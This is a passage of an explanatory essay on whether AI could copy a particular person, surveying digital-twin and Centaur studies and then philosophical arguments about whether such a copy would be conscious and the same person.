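Better knowledge of human minds would narrow the possibilities. If the AI knew that nine out of ten people with Ruth's records would travel for an old friend, it could guess that she would too. But an exact copy would depend on many such guesses. With 30 independent guesses, each 90% likely to be right, the AI would get 27 right on average, but it would get all 30 right only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Ruth's friends might still find a copy with three errors very like her.

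Even very full records would contain much less information than a brain. A transcript of 15,000 spoken words a day for 60 years would take up about 2 gigabytes, or one 250,000th of the size of the map of Ruth's connections. Video would add a great deal, and a functional copy might not need the whole map. But if Ruth never mentioned the smell of her grandmother's kitchen, and it never affected anything she did, an AI could only invent a plausible smell. The memories that influenced her behaviour most are the most likely to have left evidence, so records are better suited to making a behavioural copy than a functional one.

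### Language models that imitate particular people

Researchers have begun to test how much of a person current AI can recover from records. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The model chose the same answer as the person on 68.85% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Guessing at random would score about 27%.

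When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81.25% of their own answers. Park and colleagues therefore divided each model's score by the person's own consistency and got an average of 0.85, the source of the widely quoted 85%. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71, so the interviews added 14 points, and most of the score came from knowledge about people in general. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that in a later version of the study, the scores were 0.83 with interviews and 0.74 with demographic facts, a gap of only 9 points.

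Longer interviews had diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. The equivalent of 24 minutes of conversation added 0.08 to the demographic score, and the other 96 minutes added 0.06. In games where people divided real money, the interviews did not significantly reduce the model's errors.

Researchers now call such a model a "digital twin". *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset for building twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. In the first tests, the twins were 71.72% accurate on questions the researchers had held back, which was 87.67% of people's consistency with their own answers.

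A much harder test made these figures look less impressive. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
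|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. This measure is generous, because if people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always guessing the middle would score 0.75.

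The correlation measures how well the twins' answers reflect differences between people, such as whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. Personal data clearly improved the correlation, but a value of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

### Why a group is easier to match than a person

Peng and colleagues explain the difference between accuracy and correlation using an example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other answers 4. A model given only their background might predict 3 for both, which is wrong by one point each time. A model given all their data might predict 3 and 5. It is still wrong by one point each time, but it correctly predicts which of them feels less in control.

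The same numbers show why matching a group is easier. The model that answered 3 for both people got their average exactly right without matching either of them, because its errors were in opposite directions and canceled out. The errors in a copy of one person can't cancel out this way.

When a model is uncertain about someone, it can also reduce its expected error by predicting answers close to the average. The twins seem to have done this, since their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern in personality tests, where models often stayed near the population average even when they had text the person had written. A low average error was therefore not evidence that they had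 captured the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

The twins' average answers were often wrong as well, because many of their errors went in the same direction. The averages differed significantly from people's on 105 of the 164 outcomes. For example, the twins' answers were more accepting of hiring algorithms than those of the people they imitated.

Park and colleagues had better results with groups. Their models reproduced the outcomes of five social science experiments, including one that did not show the expected effect, and their effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98 with those in people. However, models given only demographic facts reached 0.93, so this success required little knowledge of individuals. One experiment also had a far larger effect than the others, and without it the correlation of 0.98 falls to about 0.75.

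These results are strong evidence that current twins are poor copies, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do with the same records. Nobody knows how much of the failure is due to missing information and how much to the models' limitations. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) argues that accuracy depends partly on how researchers organise a person's answers, which suggests that models do not yet use everything the answers contain. But Peng and colleagues got no better results overall when they replaced GPT-4.1 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

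Greater ability can even make a twin less accurate, because a good copy of Ruth would not know anything she didn't know. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to know it when their human counterparts did not.

### Centaur and the difference between predicting and acting

Another approach is to train a model directly on human behaviour. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Meta's language model Llama on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The final paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

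Binz and colleagues tested how well Centaur could predict people's next choices from their earlier ones, using participants whose choices it had not seen in training. It gave the choices people actually made an average probability of about 64% (a loss of 0.44), compared with about 57% (a loss of 0.56) for models that psychologists had built for individual experiments. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. It also predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its training had included no experiments on logical reasoning.

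*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can predict a person's behaviour well and still behave quite differently from that person when it acts alone. Suppose a game has two buttons, and the left one pays more often for the first 50 rounds and the right one after that. A player presses left for 55 rounds, notices the change and presses right for the last 45. A program that always predicts a repeat of the player's previous choice will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the program plays the game itself, repeating its own previous choice, and starts with the left button, it will press left in every round.

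Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When it played a similar game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. Llama predicted choices less well but adapted more naturally. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in this game, but Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining rounds did not have the usual effect on it.

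A copy of Ruth would have to act alone, because Ruth would not be alive to correct it after each choice. According to a comment on LessWrong, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that small errors build up as a model continues from its own output, until the text no longer resembles anything a person would write. AI systems now work on a single program for two weeks, which shows that errors don't have to build up like this. But those systems can test whether their code works, and a copy of Ruth would have no similar way to test whether it was still like her.

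Centaur may also be predicting choices for the wrong reasons. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to choose the letter J every time. A model that followed instructions should have predicted J. Centaur kept predicting what people had done under the real instructions, and still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. On two tasks, it beat them even when it saw only the sequence of choices. It probably relied on patterns such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. Those patterns are part of human behaviour, but we learn little from them about how people understand a task. Centaur did better with the true instructions, so it was not ignoring them completely.

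*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for human thought and its method would work on almost any data with regular patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. Binz and colleagues have some evidence that Centaur captures more than behaviour. After training, its internal activity predicted the brain activity of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. But the brain activity was averaged over whole regions, and many different processes could produce the same averages.

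A model can be useful without thinking as people do. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes AI agents that developed psychological theories from experiments on simulated participants. Centaur simulated 25 participants in each experiment. The theories could generalise to real people, which would be valuable for psychology, but this only requires Centaur to behave like people in general, not like any particular person.

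### What a perfect predictor would have to contain

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. He was answering the claim that AI trained on human text can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. His example is a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever writes the page can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. Anyone predicting the page sees 8,633 first and has to work out which primes produced it, which becomes far harder as the numbers grow.

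The same is true of mistakes. Ruth can misspell a word without effort, but predicting which word she will misspell, and how, requires detailed knowledge of her. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who acts out a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if language models thought the way humans do, since their task is different and harder.

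One critic replied that it makes little sense to rank the two tasks by difficulty, because human brains also predict what their senses will detect next, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard as predicting all text. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only that training on human text keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. That narrower claim is convincing, but it doesn't show how a model works inside. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes this point by arguing that people are predictors in the same sense as language models.

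The best predictor of a person is also not always the best copy. In the earlier example, Ruth chooses tea on 70% of mornings, so her choices on two random mornings match 58% of the time. A program that always predicts tea is right 70% of the time, so it would score about 1.2 on Park and colleagues' scale, where 1 means the program matches a person's choices as often as the person repeats them. But a copy of Ruth that never drank coffee would be less like her than one that chose it on 30% of mornings.

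A better standard for a perfect predictor is that it gives the right probabilities for everything Ruth might do in any situation. If it acted on those probabilities, it would be a behavioural copy of her by definition. It would also have to contain, in some form, every fact about her that could affect her behaviour. For example, it would have to include what she remembers of her grandmother's kitchen, because someone might one day ask her about it.

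It would not have to use those facts the way her brain does. One program can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both get 5,050, and the two methods agree whatever whole number the sum ends at, though their steps differ. For a similar reason, *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds* argues that even a model designed to represent a mental process gains little support just from fitting behaviour.

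In theory, the predictor could be a huge table listing Ruth's likely reply to every possible conversation, but a real one would have to calculate its answers from something much more compact. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Modeling some of the processes in her mind might be an efficient way to calculate the answers. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the more a prediction reveals about its subject, the more the predictor has to resemble a simulation of that subject. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how close the resemblance must be. An AI might know everything Ruth knew and answer every question as she would, but do so by working out what she would say, as the actress does.

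## Whether an exact copy would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person

An AI that answered every question as Ruth would, by working out what she would say, might feel nothing. Most people would then call it an imitation of Ruth's mind rather than a second mind. A copy replicates a mind only if it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be the copy, as there is something it is like for Ruth to hear a cello. For Ruth to live on as the copy, it must also be the same person as her.

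Whether an exact copy of a person would be conscious is a separate question from whether it would be the same person. An identical twin is conscious but is a different person, and someone under general anaesthetic is still the same person despite feeling nothing. Asking the copy would settle neither question, because an accurate copy would say that it was conscious and that it was the original person, whether or not either was true.

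### Behaviour, programs and understanding

In 1981, Ned Block described an imaginary machine to show that intelligent behaviour does not require a mind. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, and the machine stores them all. When someone types a sentence, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and gives the next line. It could talk like a person for an hour, but the programmers would have done all the thinking. Nobody could build a machine that stores so many conversations, but Block only needed it to be possible in principle.

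His argument shows that a behavioural copy could match everything Ruth says without having her mind, although some behavioural copies might still be conscious. It does not apply to a functional copy, because nothing in the table corresponds to the processes in Ruth's brain.

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching the shapes of the characters until he has an answer to pass out. Chinese speakers find the answers perfect. The man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands no Chinese. Searle meant his conclusion to cover even a program that simulates every neuron in a brain, so the argument applies to a functional copy that runs as software.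 It does not apply to a physical duplicate, since Searle thought that brains produce minds through their physical powers.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that none of Ruth's neurons understands English either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word. Both sides are then relying on intuition about a very strange case. Block had a similar example, in which the people of China act as the neurons of a single brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do.

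### Replacing Ruth's neurons one at a time

Chalmers tried to break this stalemate with an argument for functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. Applied to Ruth, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy with the same detailed organisation as Ruth's brain would feel nothing.
2. Surgeons replace one of her neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. They continue until no neurons remain.
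3. Every new part does the old part's job, so Ruth's behaviour never changes.
4. If the final system feels nothing, her experience must either vanish suddenly or fade along the way.
5. Both are very implausible, so her experience probably stays, and the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could end it. The surgeons could then turn Ruth's experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. If they replaced the neuron piece by piece, a few molecules would determine whether she had any experience at all. Chalmers points out that no known law of nature contains a jump like that.

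To show what is wrong with fading, he imagines the patient, Ruth, at a basketball game. Halfway through the replacement, the bright red and yellow uniforms look faint pink and muddy brown to her, and the roar of the crowd is a distant rumble. But she still says the colours are dazzling and the noise is giving her a headache, and she believes it. She is alert and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything she is experiencing, and she has no way of finding out.

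A companion argument concerns whether the copy would have the same kind of experience. Suppose a silicon circuit produced an experience of blue where Ruth's neurons produce one of red. If surgeons installed the circuit as a backup and flipped a switch between the two, the apple in front of her would look red, then blue, then red again, and she would never notice. Chalmers finds this equally hard to believe, but he says both arguments show what is plausible and neither is a proof.

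Searle accepted that experience might fade as chips replaced a patient's neurons, but thought that she would notice. She would try to cry out that she was going blind, and would hear her own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in her head could produce this horrified thought. Her remaining neurons behave exactly as they would have without the surgery, and the chips do what the neurons they replaced would have done. The reply is convincing unless thoughts can change without any change in how the brain works.

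Other critics doubt that anyone could make the chips. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. That might prevent a functional copy of Ruth in silicon, but Chalmers claims only that such a copy would be conscious if it existed.

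Block's objection is more serious. Chalmers assumes that nothing is wrong with the half-silicon Ruth, because all of her parts do their usual jobs. But if experience depends on biology, her ability to observe her own experience has failed, even though no outside test can detect the failure. Chalmers would then be assuming part of what he wants to prove.

Mogensen (2025), *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, may offer the best objection, because it avoids both fading and sudden disappearance. Suppose that Ruth's experience of the game is a particular pattern of activity across her whole brain, and that only brain activity can be an experience. The surgery preserves the pattern but gradually replaces what carries it, until it is no longer clear whether the pattern counts as brain activity. "Brain" is a vague word, like "heap", so no single neuron marks the boundary. In the middle of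 the process, there is no definite answer to whether Ruth is having her original vivid experience, but she is definitely not having a different one, such as seeing faint pink while believing that she sees red.

Mogensen's proposal shows that Chalmers's options do not cover every case. But it implies that, for a while, there is no fact about whether a woman chatting about the game feels anything at all, which is much harder to accept than a vague boundary between heaps and non-heaps. The proposal also gives no reason to prefer a biological theory. Chalmers's argument therefore remains good evidence that a functional copy would be conscious, but someone who already has grounds for a biological theory can reject the argument without contradicting themselves.

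### A theory in which the hardware matters

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, conflicts with functionalism in a different way. Tononi starts from features he thinks every experience has, such as being a unified whole. He argues that a physical system can have these features only if its parts affect one another so that the whole has causal powers beyond those of the separate parts. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how far this is so.

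Systems that do the same job can differ in Φ, the amount of integrated information. For example, a light that stays on for three seconds after someone presses a button could be built in two ways. In one version, two switches count down from three together, and the next position of each depends on the other. In the other, three switches pass the signal along a one-way chain, one step a second. The two versions look the same from outside, but the chain has no feedback, so its Φ is zero. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reproduces a published example of three small networks that perform the same function but differ in Φ.

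*What we are is more than what we do* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2021) points out that machines could in principle perform any computation without feedback, though not always in practice. Ordinary computers contain feedback, but their parts connect very differently from neurons. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that, according to Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a computer simulating a brain would probably break down into many tiny systems with low Φ. The software makes no difference, because only the physical machine has causes and effects. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2014) concludes that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion.

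The theory allows for conscious machines. Albantakis and Tononi say that a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. According to *AI and Consciousness*, the theory even implies that engineers could easily design AI with as much consciousness as they liked.

Chalmers and Tononi could therefore agree that Ruth would still be conscious if surgeons replaced her neurons with chips wired in the same way. They would disagree if engineers then moved the chips' work, a few chips at a time, onto one ordinary processor. Chalmers extends his argument to a similar case, in which tiny people replace the neurons and gradually take over one another's jobs until one person does everything using written notes, much like the man in Searle's room. He thinks the system as a whole still has experiences if the notes preserve the causal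 organisation. A supporter of Tononi's theory has to accept that Ruth's experience could disappear during such a process without her noticing.

Behavioural experiments cannot decide between functionalism and Tononi and Koch's theory, since both versions of Ruth would report the same experiences. Tononi and Koch rely partly on evidence from human brains. Their theory offers an explanation of why the cerebral cortex produces consciousness while the cerebellum, which has more neurons, does not, and this gives the theory some support. But the cortex and the cerebellum also have different functions, so a functionalist can explain the contrast too.

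### Whether only living things can be conscious

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. In a prize-winning essay quoted in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, he calls consciousness "more likely a property of life than of computation".

He argues partly that simulating something usually doesn't produce it. Nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts rain, so a simulated brain need not be conscious. Chalmers accepts the point about rain but replies that a simulated computer really is a computer. A simulation preserves whatever depends only on organisation, so the comparison with rain doesn't help until we know whether consciousness depends only on organisation, as computing does, or on something more, as wetness does.

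Seth supports his view by arguing that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, and that the brain makes such guesses about the body as well as the world. A living body has to keep itself alive, and Seth argues that this need extends to individual cells. For example, some of a neuron's spikes protect it from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so its signalling and its survival are parts of the same process.

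These facts are weak evidence that no simulation could be conscious, because a sufficiently detailed model could include metabolism and its effects on Ruth's neurons. Seth must also claim that actual metabolism matters for consciousness, not just its effects. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

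### A copy made while Ruth is alive

Even if a copy of Ruth is conscious, it may not be Ruth. Suppose a scanner copies her on Monday without harming her, and a conscious functional copy wakes up in a computer. Ruth goes home and practises the cello. The copy remembers buying the cello but doesn't feel her playing it. By Tuesday the two have different memories, and few people would say that the copy owned her house.

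Chalmers uses a case like this to argue against destructive uploading, in which the scan destroys the brain. If the copy isn't Ruth when she survives the scan, it is hard to see how killing her could make it her. Massimo Pigliucci considers this decisive, and says in a 2014 chapter that anyone who chooses destructive uploading has "just committed suicide". In its online summary of the chapter, IEET objects that Chalmers had already made the same argument and that Pigliucci does not discuss gradual replacement.

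Whether the argument succeeds depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On a biological view, Ruth survives only as long as her brain or living body does, so the copy is someone else whether or not the scan kills her. This view fits well with the case where Ruth is still alive after the scan.

On a psychological view, Ruth continues to exist as long as someone's mental life continues hers. As Olson describes it, the upload's mental properties would resemble yours and come from them, much as your mental properties today came from yesterday's. The copy meets this condition because its memory of the kitchen comes from Ruth's. But Ruth on Tuesday meets it too. Only one of them is holding a cello, so they are different people and can't both be the Ruth of Monday morning.

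On a closest-continuer theory, only the best candidate is Ruth, which avoids the contradiction. If the woman with the cello survives the scan, she is Ruth; otherwise, the copy is. But suppose her heart stops during the scan and a nurse tries to revive her. Whether the copy is Ruth now depends on whether the nurse succeeds, although this changes nothing about the copy itself.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which he called relation R, rather than identity. He imagined surgeons putting the two halves of a person's brain into separate bodies, where each half keeps the person's memories and character. If only one half survived, we would say the person had survived. If both survive, neither can be the same person as the original, but it would be strange to consider this as bad as death. Parfit concluded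 that one person can have relation R to two later people. On his view, both the woman at home and the copy give Ruth what matters in survival.

Parfit's view removes the contradiction, but many people would reject one of its consequences. If Ruth learned on Monday evening that someone was about to kill her painlessly, the copy's existence should be nearly as good for her as going on living. Her fear would show that people care about more than relation R, but not that they have good reason to. The psychologist Susan Blackmore goes further and holds that nobody survives even from one moment to the next. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012) reports that she finds this liberating.

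The 931 philosophers surveyed in 2009 were far from agreement on related questions. Chalmers reports that 34% favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38% leaned towards saying the person survives and 31% towards saying the person dies.

### Slow and fast replacement

Chalmers's argument on the other side starts with gradual uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Ruth's brain each month with working equivalents, and she stays conscious throughout. She is surely still Ruth after the first month. If no single month's surgery turns her into someone else, she is still Ruth after a hundred months, when none of her original neurons are left. The surgeons could then do the same in hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to say how fast they would have to work for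 her to die. At the limit, they replace her whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

This conclusion contradicts the one drawn from the case of the living original, so at least one of the arguments must fail. Chalmers thinks an optimist should answer the case of the living original with Parfit's idea, and a pessimist should insist that the intermediate stages matter. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but would hesitate before trying it.

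The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both destructive and gradual uploading. With destructive uploading, Ruth could be in Australia at one moment and in a computer in the United States the next, without passing through anywhere in between, and they argue that objects do not move like that. Chalmers replied that a university can move from one town to another by decree. His example shows that the rule does not hold for all objects, but a university is partly a matter of convention, and a person may not be. Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading has the same problem, because at some moment the computer must assemble the data and bring the copy into existence. This objection is weaker, because in the process Chalmers describes, each new part joins a working brain, so there is no such moment.

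Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that a person survives both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy or survives neither. Replacing a brain's neurons would take about a thousand days at a thousand neurons a second, about a day at a million a second, and less than two minutes at a billion a second. It would seem arbitrary to pick a speed above which the person no longer survives.

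Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, answers that speed matters for ordinary objects too. A tree survives the gradual replacement of its cells, but destroying and replacing them all at once would produce a new tree. Weber attributes the difference to how much an object's earlier states cause its later ones. If surgeons replace a brain slowly, the brain at each stage helps produce the next, but if they replace it all at once, the scanner and the builders cause nearly all of the result. Because this is a matter of degree, Weber doesn't need an exact speed limit. This is a good reason to treat the two methods differently, but Parfit could accept the difference and still deny that it matters to Ruth.

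### What the theories imply for each kind of copy

On consciousness, the theories disagree most about the functional copy:

| View | Physical duplicate | Functional copy on an ordinary computer | Behavioural copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism (Chalmers) | conscious | conscious, with experiences like Ruth's | depends on its inner organisation |
| Searle | conscious | running the program is not enough | behaving like Ruth is not enough |
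| Integrated information theory | conscious | almost no experience | almost none on an ordinary computer |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | conscious, if alive | probably not conscious | probably not, unless it is alive |

Running the functional copy on brain-like hardware would change the answer in the third row, and might change Seth's answer if the hardware were similar enough to a living thing.

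The next table assumes that the copy is conscious and that someone made it from a scan or from records:

| View | Physical duplicate | Functional copy | Behavioural copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | someone else | someone else | someone else |
| Closest continuer | Ruth, if the original is gone | Ruth, if the original is gone | probably someone else |
| Parfit | has what matters, even if Ruth is alive | has what matters, even if Ruth is alive | has only part of what matters |

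A physical duplicate is therefore the safest choice for anyone who wants a conscious copy, but its extra accuracy does nothing to make it Ruth. On the biological view, even a copy perfect to the last molecule is only her twin. Gradual replacement might preserve Ruth with less accuracy, because on Weber's account a functional copy that grew out of her own brain could be Ruth even if an identical one built from a scan was not.

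A behavioural copy has the weakest claim to be Ruth, because the psychological views require its memories to come from hers. If an AI built the copy from her letters and had to guess how her grandmother's kitchen smelled, the copy would not remember that smell, even if the guess was right.
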